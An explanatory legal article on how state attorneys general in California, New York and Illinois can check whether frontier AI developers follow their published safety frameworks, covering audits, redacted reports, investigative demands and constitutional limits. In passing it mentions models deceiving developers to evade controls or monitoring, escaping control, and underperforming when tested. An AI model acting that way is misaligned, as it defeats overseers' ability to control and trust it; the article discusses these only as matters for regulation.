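# State attorney-general audits of AI developers: legal powers, private auditors and the capacity to do the work

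## What it means for a state to audit an AI developer

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A safety framework is the company's written account of how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. In each state, the state attorney general enforces this duty. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, usually elected, who investigates and sues on the state's behalf. Most of the evidence of whether a company followed its framework is inside the company. One way to get at that evidence is an audit, in which someone independent of the developer carries out a structured check of whether it met stated criteria and gives a reasoned conclusion.

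### Why the job fell to attorneys general

State attorneys general were pursuing AI companies before any of these laws existed. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes how they use general statutes on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy. In 2024, for example, the Texas attorney general investigated a healthcare technology company over allegedly misleading statements about its generative AI product. According to the commentary, an attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, a written order to produce documents, answer questions or testify before any lawsuit begins, and offices in several states often investigate a company together. Many attorneys general are also elected, which gives them a reason to act early. Some cite federal inaction. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* reports that Attorney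 General Jackson said at the announcement of a joint task force that "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place."

Most of that activity concerned chatbots, children and consumer claims. It helps explain why the attorney general's office was an available choice, but not so much why legislators wanted it to police catastrophic risk. Under a July 2025 version of California's SB 53, the attorney general would have run the system for reporting serious incidents and could have changed the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law removed both roles but kept the attorney general's power to sue. Incident reports now go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, which the legislature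 would have to adopt for them to take effect.

New York and Illinois split the work in a similar way. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York gave rulemaking to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois gave most of the administration to its emergency management agency. In all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law's central duties in court, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that private citizens have no right to sue over them. If the attorney general does not check whether a company followed its framework, nobody else can sue the company for failing to do so.

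### Which companies the laws cover

A company must publish a framework if it has trained a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The revenue total includes affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group can meet the threshold. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue is a "frontier developer" with lighter duties and does not have to publish a framework.

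Few companies meet the laws' thresholds. MultiState (2025) lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples of the developers California was targeting, and the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI for Illinois. A commentary on the Illinois law in Mondaq (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company may own several of these models, so the number of companies an attorney general's office has to watch should grow more slowly. The same commentary interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the company has its offices.

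### What a safety framework promises

The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user.

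A framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters connected with that risk. These include "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capability, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and managing the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The full list appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. Illinois copied the list almost word for word.

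That clause contains no threshold. The legislature chose the topic and left the company to write the content. To take an invented example, a company might write:

> Before release we will run every new frontier model through twenty hacking exercises. If a model completes ten or more, we will not release it until additional safeguards are in place.

The twenty exercises and the limit of ten are not in the statute. But once the company publishes the sentence, it has to comply with it, because the law sets a civil penalty for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Another company might write only that it "considers cyber risk when making release decisions", which would give an auditor very little to check.

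### Following a framework and having a good one

This leaves room for two different inquiries. In a compliance check, the auditor examines whether the company did what it promised in its framework. In the example, that means checking whether staff ran all twenty exercises on the model, counted the results correctly, and held back the release if the count reached ten. An adequacy check is about whether the promise itself was strong enough. The auditor would consider whether the exercises are hard enough to reveal a model that could attack a power grid, and whether a model that completes nine of them is safe to sell.

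*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) covers only compliance and treats reviews of adequacy as separate work. It starts from the premise that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies adhere to their frameworks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for broader audits that would verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They acknowledge that this depends on auditors having meaningful standards to apply.

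For an attorney general, the difference between a broken promise and a weak one is partly a matter of what a court would accept. A company that breaks a promise in its framework violates the plain terms of the statute, but a company that keeps a weak promise probably does not, so long as its framework covers all ten topics. This gives companies some reason to promise little, since every precise commitment is another they could break. The laws reduce this incentive a little by making frameworks public, so anyone can compare them, and by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. An attorney general could therefore see a company lower its standard and might still have no claim against it.

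### One claim, examined three ways

A large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, so statements like "we tested the model for cyberattack capability before release" will be common. Such a statement can create legal exposure in two ways. If the developer's framework promised the test and nobody ran it, the developer violated its framework. If the statement is materially false or misleading, the developer violated a separate rule on statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

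An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can or will do. Someone gives the model hacking exercises and records how many it completes. The developer can do this, and so can an outside laboratory a year later. The later result might cast doubt on what the company reported, but it cannot establish that the company ran a test before release. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it.)

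In an *audit*, the auditor looks for evidence of each part of the sentence. For "the model", the auditor checks which version was tested, because developers go on adjusting a model after testing it and the version that customers received may differ. The "cyberattack capability" tested has to match what the framework committed the company to measure. To check "before release", the auditor compares the dates on the test logs with the date of deployment, which has a legal definition. Under California's law, giving an outside party access mainly to evaluate a model does not count as deploying it. The auditor may run an evaluation, but will also read records and interview staff, and will then give a conclusion with some indication of how much confidence it deserves.

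An *investigation* begins with a suspicion that somebody broke the law. For example, an employee might tell the attorney general that the tests finished a week after customers got access. The office can then issue a civil investigative demand for the logs and question the people who approved the announcement. It has to ask what those people knew when they wrote the announcement, which an auditor could leave alone, because the good-faith exception depends on it. An investigation ends in a lawsuit, a settlement or a closed file. The office may close a file because it lacks evidence, so a closed file does not mean that the tests were sound.

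### Who does the auditing

"A state audit" can refer to three arrangements, which news coverage tends to confuse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an outside firm every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework and transparency requirements. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require such an audit. The Washington Examiner, however, described the law as enabling "independent inspections of AI systems", which sounds like the work of state inspectors.

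The table compares that arrangement with the two in which the state is in charge. For those two, it describes the usual position, which a statute or contract could change.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who owns the report | Who may read it in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State staff** | The attorney general assigns employees | The state | The state | The attorney general's office |
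| **State-contracted auditor** | The attorney general hires a firm | The state | The state, if the contract provides for it | The attorney general's office and the firm |
| **Developer-retained auditor (Illinois)** | The developer | The developer | The Act does not settle ownership; the developer must keep an unredacted copy | The developer and the firm; the attorney general receives a redacted copy |

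The last column matters most to an attorney general. Under the Illinois Act, the developer may remove material from the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It then publishes the redacted report and sends the same version to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Under the audit provisions, the attorney general gets only a redacted copy, even on request. Another part of the Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the attorney general, so the drafters evidently expected that the office might sometimes obtain one, though they did not explain how.

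The Act partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor each year.

A state can make developers pay for oversight without letting them choose who does it. The Illinois General Assembly also required each large developer to pay a share of the emergency management agency's costs of administering the Act, but this gives developers no say in whom the agency employs. A state could fund its own auditors in the same way, although Illinois has not applied the fee to audits.

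### Power without expertise, expertise without independence

An attorney general can compel a developer to hand over its test records, but the office may not have anyone who can judge them. In the hacking example, a lawyer might catch a false claim just by comparing the dates. A specialist is needed to judge whether the exercises were too easy, whether the testers gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, or whether the model performed below its true ability because it was being tested. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, apparently the first in any state. The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the office was looking for attorneys to staff it.

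The people who can answer the technical questions mostly work for the developers, or for outside organisations that need the developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors usually get confidential access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. They propose a larger and better-governed profession of private auditors, with disclosure of financial ties and new payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They argue this would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise. Several of them work at organisations that assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in this proposal, though their account of developers' control is also unflattering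 to their own field.

The same paper also has evidence that governments can learn to do this. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested some models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But both are national bodies that specialise in AI, while an attorney general's office is mainly a litigation practice with many other cases to run. If the office hired a private firm, it could combine its legal powers with the firm's technical skill. It would still have to choose from a small pool of firms, some of which will want the developers as clients.

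## What state laws and bills let an attorney general inspect

No provision in the California, New York or Illinois frontier AI laws expressly lets the attorney general audit a developer or hire a firm to do it. Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor, while the other two states do not require an audit. The attorneys general get a limited set of documents and the right to sue. Only the Illinois law entitles the office to ask for a document, a redacted audit report that the developer must already have sent.

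The table shows what each frontier law, as enacted, lets an attorney general inspect. It leaves out the investigative powers that attorneys general have under older, general statutes.

| | Receives without asking | May demand | May commission | May sue over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Incident reports within 72 hours; a redacted audit report each year, from 2028; any reports from safety staff | The audit report, still redacted | Nothing | Missing or defective documents; false statements; unreported incidents; a broken framework; a missing audit |
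| **New York, RAISE Act** (in force January 2027) | Nothing; another state office must "consider" passing reports on | Nothing | Nothing | The same, except for the audit |
| **California, SB 53** | Any reports from safety staff | Nothing | Nothing | The same, except for the audit |

### What arrives without asking

Illinois gives its attorney general the most information about safety incidents. Under the enrolled text published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer must report each critical safety incident to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also allows about 72 hours, but the report goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. California developers have 15 days to report to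 the Office of Emergency Services.

These reports are short. In Illinois, a developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but does not have to attach logs or test results. Fewer events also qualify than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. Under all three laws, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could therefore have its most capable model stolen and owe no incident report under these laws if nobody had yet been hurt.

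One category of incident does not depend on harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California adopted the narrow definition late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the restriction of some incident categories to events that cause harm among several changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns.

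Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. An attorney general might learn more from these summaries than from the incident reports, because they cover models that outsiders often cannot test. But none of the three states requires developers to send them to the attorney general. In Illinois they go to the emergency management agency, and the attorney general receives only a written notice if the developer chooses a different schedule. The Illinois Act requires both offices to restrict who can see "reports related to internal use", so its drafters seem to have assumed that the agency would share the summaries with the attorney general.

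Under New York's RAISE Act, the office in the Department of Financial Services may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion, and it "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general, "as appropriate". The office could therefore consider sending them, decide against it and still comply with the Act. The two offices will probably cooperate in practice, since only the attorney general can bring the lawsuit, but the Act does not let the attorney general require it.

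California's arrangement is even weaker on this point. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which could include the attorney general's office. The clause also mentions reports from employees, but not the internal-use summaries.

California and Illinois protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the frontier law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. In Illinois they can use the attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline. California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on these reports every year from 2027. According to the committee's analysis, legislators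 removed contractors from the California protection, which matters because developers use contractors for some of the work. RAISE has no whistleblower section, so New York employees have to rely on the state's general law.

Of these channels, an employee's report seems most likely to alert an attorney general to a specific broken promise. An incident report comes only after something has gone badly wrong, and a company that skipped a test has little reason to say so in a summary.

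Illinois and New York also require each large developer to register and to name a contact person for inquiries about the law from government bodies. An attorney general can write to this person, but neither law requires the person to answer or to hand over any records.

### Whether Illinois's attorney general sees the whole audit report

Under the enacted text of SB 315, the attorney general receives only a redacted copy of the annual audit report, even on request. Summaries of the law disagree on this point.

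Two clauses cover the attorney general's access to the report. One requires the developer, within 30 days of receiving the report, to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The other requires the developer to give both offices access to the report "with redactions, upon request", and permits the same redactions as the Act allows in published documents. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, also describes the attorney general's copy as redacted.

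The bill's history makes it hard to argue that the second clause gives the attorney general more than the copy already sent, even though the clause otherwise adds nothing. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which would have let the attorney general request the report "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law", and so see close to the full document. Eight days later she filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced those words with the present ones. Anyone summarising the bill between the two amendments could correctly have said that the attorney general could see nearly everything, which may explain the disagreement.

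It is not clear who wanted the change. Capitol News Illinois reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Secure AI, Anthropic and the emergency management agency, and that they clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. It does not link any of them to the attorney general's access in particular.

The second amendment also postponed the first audits from 2027 to 2028 and changed what the auditor has to report. The earlier version required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance". The Act instead requires the auditor to say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe "material deviations", so an auditor who finds a small breach can now leave it out. But the auditor must now describe the methods used, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts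 of interest among the people involved. If the developer leaves those parts unredacted, an attorney general could at least judge how thorough the audit was.

This amendment removed the attorney general's right to ask for the full report, but it also exempted unredacted reports from public-records disclosure, along with any of the auditor's notes and work papers that reach the attorney general. The most likely explanation is that the drafters expected the office to obtain the report through an ordinary investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years after that, so the office would have a copy to demand.

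For example, suppose the invented company from earlier, which promised to run twenty hacking exercises before every release, ran only fifteen and released the model anyway.

1. In autumn 2028 the auditor finds that five exercises are missing. The auditor has to decide whether this is a material deviation and, if so, to describe it and explain why it happened.
2. The company receives the report. It decides that a list of the missing exercises would show attackers which of the model's abilities nobody had measured, and it blacks out most of the paragraph on cybersecurity grounds.
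3. The attorney general receives the redacted copy, with a note that the missing text concerns "details of cybersecurity testing". The office asks for the report and gets the same pages again.

The company may redact only what is necessary, so an excessive redaction would make the document defective, and the attorney general could sue over that, but without having read the redacted text. The auditor would not have checked the redactions either, because the company makes them after the auditor has finished. The following year's auditor could review them, since the audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction rules.

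That section also requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports and avoid false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The auditor would still examine how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must cover that.

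The attorney general might not see a report until 2029. The duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. An auditor who reports within the first year will have less than a year of compliance to examine.

A developer may also be able to follow federal rules instead of the Illinois scheme. The state's emergency management agency is to designate federal laws or guidance that meet conditions set in the Act, including an independent audit requirement at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets them. The Act does not provide for the attorney general to receive the federal audit report. New York, by contrast, requires developers that switch to federal incident reporting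 to send copies to the state.

### How audit duties disappeared and came back

The audit clause in SB 315 traces back to California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety and security protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework) and give the attorney general access to it. The final version would also have required an annual audit by an outside firm, starting in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, which published its recommendations in June 2025.

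SB 53 was meant to put those recommendations into effect. For a time it also required audits, though starting much later, in 2030. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of that requirement first among the changes that narrowed the bill, and calls the result "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The business groups named in the analysis either opposed the bill or would oppose it unless legislators amended it further, while Anthropic supported it.

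An early version of New York's RAISE Act required an annual audit, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill in June 2025. The 2026 amendment then replaced the article they had passed with one that resembles California's law and also has no audit requirement. The new article lets the office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to collect more information, which it might then share with the attorney general. A power over reporting and publication probably does not extend to making developers pay for an audit.

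Meanwhile, legislators elsewhere kept proposing audits. Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, both introduced in 2025, would have required an annual audit by a firm of the developer's choosing. The sponsor of HB 3506, Representative Daniel Didech, returned in the same session with HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. This bill gave the attorney general a far larger role than the eventual law does:

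- Developers would have sent incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to the attorney general, with no other agency in between.
- Theft or accidental release of model weights would have counted as an incident whether or not anyone was hurt.
- The attorney general could have inspected the unredacted audit report on request, and could have updated the definitions of covered models and companies by rule.

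HB 4705 also addressed weak promises. It would have required a developer to write a plan that, if carried out successfully, "would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk". Separately, it would have banned the use or deployment of a model that posed such a risk. An attorney general could then have sued a company that followed its plan if the plan was too weak, but would have had to prove what level of risk was unreasonable. The annual audit would not have settled that question, because the auditor's task was to report on whether the developer had complied with its plan, whether any passages were too unclear to judge compliance, whether redactions were reasonable, and whether any statements might be false.

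The General Assembly passed SB 315 instead. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, though Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July. Illinois brought back the audit that California and New York had dropped, but left out the attorney general's access to the unredacted report and HB 4705's standard for judging the plan itself.

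New York may give its attorney general more access than Illinois does. S10373, a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May, would add an annual check by a "third party verifier" to RAISE. As in Illinois, the developer would hire and pay the verifier, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to keep the unredacted report for at least five years, and the attorney general and the office in Financial Services could each inspect it on request. In the example of the missing exercises, New York's attorney general could read the paragraph that is blacked out in the copy Illinois's attorney general receives.

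The verifier's report would also be more useful to an enforcement lawyer than the Illinois auditor's. Besides any failure to follow the framework, it would have to identify where the framework needs more clarity and detail, which would expose promises too vague to check. It would also have to assess whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and compare the findings with what the developer had told the public, the attorney general and other government bodies about catastrophic risk. A mismatch would give the attorney general initial evidence for a false-statement case. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing the report.

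Until the end of 2028, a developer could choose any verifier if neither had a financial stake in the other. The office in Financial Services would have to issue accreditation rules by 1 July 2028, and from 1 January 2029 only accredited verifiers could verify developers. Accredited verifiers would need staff with expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models, and a way to handle conflicts of interest. The office could withdraw accreditation, and it could bar a verifier's employees from joining a developer for a period after they leave. It would also set how much access developers must provide and the minimum content of the report, and it would review all these rules every year.

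This staged start seems sensible, because few firms can do this work now and requiring accreditation from the first day might leave developers with nobody to hire. But the first reports would come from verifiers that no public body had approved. The attorney general would also have no formal part in accreditation. The office could sue a developer that failed to get a report, but it could not reject the developer's choice of verifier or order a second check if the first looked poor.

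New York's S10373 began in the Senate's Committee on Internet and Technology. In mid-July 2026, Latham & Watkins still listed the state as having no audit requirement.

SB 1047, HB 4705, the 11 May version of SB 315 and S10373 each proposed letting the attorney general see the developer's protocol or audit report with few or no redactions, but none was law in mid-July 2026. In every audit clause, including the one Illinois enacted, the developer hires the auditor. None of these proposals would have let an attorney general appoint one.

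### What an express power to inspect looks like

Other laws do contain such a power, including one in California. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, may audit whether a business complies with the state's consumer privacy act, and can subpoena witnesses and records to do so. Its regulations allow it to audit a company to investigate a possible violation, because the company's handling of personal information poses a significant risk, or because the company has broken privacy law before. The agency need not announce the audit in advance, and if the company does not cooperate, it can issue a subpoena or seek a warrant.

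The frontier laws lack the second of those grounds, which lets an agency open an audit because an activity is risky, without waiting for an employee to come forward. But the power belongs to the privacy agency, not the attorney general, and covers only the state's privacy act. The agency could use an audit to examine whether an AI developer had mishandled people's personal information, but not whether the developer had tested a model for hacking ability.

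Article 92 of the EU AI Act is closer to what an attorney general would need. It lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has requested from the provider are not enough to establish compliance. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

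An attorney general with powers like these could investigate the missing hacking exercises, starting with a request for the test records. If the records did not resolve the question, the office could appoint a specialist, require the company to give them access to the model, and have them run the five exercises the company had skipped. The results might show whether the omission had hidden a dangerous ability, but they would not prove what the company knew when it released the model. The specialist would work for the state, which would receive the whole report.

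A state legislature could write a similar clause, but it would have to settle how the attorney general's office would pay its own experts and securely handle what they found. This is easier for the Commission, which already has a specialist AI office and a list of experts to draw on.

### What general consumer-protection powers add

Until a legislature does that, an attorney general who wants more than the frontier laws provide has to use older statutes. SB 315 and RAISE leave these in place, since both provide that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. The three states' older powers differ, including in how well they fit a case about catastrophic risk.

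In Illinois, the main one is the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act. The attorney general can require a company to file a written report under oath, question people under oath and examine records. The office can use these powers when a company appears to have engaged in a practice the act forbids, or when the office believes that investigating such a practice would be in the public interest. In the hacking example, suppose the company had also told customers that the model "passed our full set of cybersecurity tests". That statement could be deceptive, and the attorney general could investigate on that basis and demand the test logs and the unredacted audit report. The office might also seek the auditor's notes from the audit firm, which the drafters of the public-records exemption seem to have anticipated.

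A consumer statute fits less well if the company said nothing to customers. A promise to protect model weights from theft, or to manage the risks of a model used only by the company's own staff, is meant to protect the public. The company would probably argue that breaking such a promise does not deceive anyone who buys its products, so the statute gives the attorney general no right to the records. The attorney general could reply that business customers may well read the company's published framework before they choose a supplier.

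New York's attorney general depends less on consumers, because section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the office investigate repeated or persistent fraud or illegality by a business and issue subpoenas. Breaches of RAISE would presumably count as illegality once that law is in force. A single skipped test might not count as repeated or persistent, but skipping the same test for several models would fit the statute better.

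California's attorney general appears to have the most direct route to inspecting a developer's records. The state's Government Code allows the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, to inspect records and issue subpoenas on matters within their departments' jurisdiction. Because the attorney general enforces SB 53, these powers should cover an inquiry into whether a developer followed its framework, without the office having to show that consumers were misled. This partly makes up for how little information the office receives under SB 53 itself.

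These powers let an attorney general obtain existing records and testimony from people who know what happened. That may be enough to establish, for example, whether staff ran all twenty exercises before release, but it is less useful for judging whether the exercises were any good. A subpoena for documents does not normally entitle the state to run the company's model, and none of these statutes gives the office someone who could interpret the results.

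The attorney general can also sue first and then obtain documents and testimony from the company through ordinary civil discovery. But the office needs enough facts to file a complaint, and under RAISE it may have to get them from the company's own publications, press reports or employees willing to talk.

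## Legal limits on a compelled audit

A developer that receives a subpoena or a civil investigative demand can comply, negotiate or challenge it. Whether a challenge succeeds depends mostly on what the state has asked for. Suppose the attorney general drafts two orders for the hypothetical company that promised to run twenty hacking exercises before release and ran only fifteen.

The first order gives the company thirty days to send the logs of every hacking exercise it ran on the model, the records showing which version it tested, and the messages in which managers approved the release. The second requires the company to admit two investigators and a specialist to its offices the next morning and give them a working copy of the model with the safeguards switched off, so that they can run the five missing exercises themselves. A court would probably enforce the first order but, under present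 statutes, would probably block the second.

### The order for documents

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it limits orders to hand over papers as well as physical searches. The company would argue that the state has no evidence of a violation and is looking for some. The standard reply is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a U.S. Supreme Court case that arose from something very like a compliance audit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and the producers had reported how they were complying. About four years later, with no evidence that anyone had gone back to the old practices, the FTC asked for new and much more detailed reports. Two companies refused, calling the request a fishing expedition.

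The Court ruled for the FTC even on the assumption that the agency was on a fishing expedition, as the companies claimed. An agency that enforces a law may investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or to assure itself that nobody is violating it. An order is permissible if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. California's Supreme Court applied the same test to state investigative subpoenas in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961).

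The first order easily meets the second and third conditions because it names particular records, and each bears on whether the company kept its promise. An order for "all documents concerning safety" would be much easier to challenge. The company's better argument is that the attorney general lacks the authority to issue the first order, especially in a state where the attorney general has to rely on a consumer-protection statute and the promise was not made to consumers.

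A company that thinks an order is too broad should first ask the office to narrow it. The salt companies never did this, and the U.S. Supreme Court held it against them, saying that courts may expect a company to have made reasonable efforts with the agency before challenging an order as excessive.

*Morton Salt* only partly supports the state, because Congress had expressly authorised the FTC to require special reports and the salt companies were already under a court decree. No frontier AI law gives an attorney general a similar power. New York's courts have asked agencies to show some factual basis for an investigation, so a routine check on a company that nobody suspects would be legally riskier there. A tip from an employee that five exercises were missing would probably be enough of a basis.

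### The visit

*Morton Salt* also contains a developer's best argument against the second order. One of the salt companies warned that if the FTC won, it could demand "reports" from car makers that included the cars. The Court called the example extravagant and said the FTC's power would stop "considerably short" of it. A developer would argue that demanding a working copy of its model is like demanding the car, because the model is the product itself rather than a report about it.

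The visit raises a separate problem, because entering business premises without consent normally requires a warrant. There is an exception for closely regulated businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for searches of this kind:

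1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It tells owners that inspections will happen and limits their time, place and scope.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an operator who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the ordinance down because operators could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

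The state could argue that frontier AI should be the fifth closely regulated industry. In *Patel* the Court observed that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, whereas legislators passed the frontier laws because they concluded that these models might. But the laws are new, and they do not require developers to hold licenses or submit to inspections.

Even if a court accepted the argument, the second order would fail *Burger*'s third condition, because none of the three states' frontier laws provides for inspections. Whether it meets the second condition, that warrantless inspections be necessary, is arguable. Surprise mattered in *Burger* because stolen cars move through a junkyard quickly, but a state can order a developer to preserve its logs. The state might answer that a company with a week's notice could present a safer version of the model than the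 one it sold.

An attorney general has lawful ways to inspect a developer's premises, but they take longer. A legislature could authorise inspections and let the developer object to a judge before complying, which would satisfy *Patel*. It could also provide for administrative warrants. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, a judge can issue one based on a neutral inspection plan, without evidence that the particular company did anything wrong.

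The remaining route is a court order at the end of a lawsuit. In a 1944 antitrust case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a decree that gave the Department of Justice broad "visitatorial" (inspection) powers. The Court refused to enforce another clause, which required reports on any matter in the judgment, because the clause was too indefinite. An attorney general who wants inspection rights in a decree should therefore specify what the company has to show and when.

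### Challenging a demand in federal court

A state attorney general usually needs a state court order to enforce an investigative demand. Under the Texas consumer statute, for example, a recipient may ask a Texas court to set the demand aside, or refuse and wait for the state to sue. The recipient faces contempt penalties only if it defies a final court order, but hiding or destroying documents to avoid compliance is a crime.

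States argued that federal courts should not hear challenges to a demand nobody had enforced, because it had not yet harmed anyone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, accepted that argument in 2022, when Twitter challenged a Texas demand for its content-moderation records.

A Supreme Court decision has now made the argument much weaker. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group that runs pregnancy centres. The subpoena sought advertising, support for the group's medical claims, and information about its donors, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* describes how the lower federal courts dismissed the group's lawsuit because no court had yet compelled it to disclose anything. The Supreme Court unanimously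 reversed them on 29 April 2026. A demand for donors' names discourages people from associating with a group, and the Court held that this harm begins when the state makes the demand and lasts "for as long as it remains outstanding".

In *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and sent the case back to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, for further proceedings. *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, notes that recipients must still produce facts showing concrete harm, overbreadth or poor tailoring. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) is more enthusiastic, calling the ruling a potentially powerful tool for recipients, especially if a demand burdens speech, association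 or another federal right.

A test log does not identify donors, so an AI developer would find it hard to use *First Choice* to challenge the first order. The developer would have a stronger case if the attorney general also asked for its correspondence with advocacy groups, or for the names of people who helped it lobby against an AI bill. The attorney general's office does not need either to find out whether there were really twenty exercises rather than fifteen.

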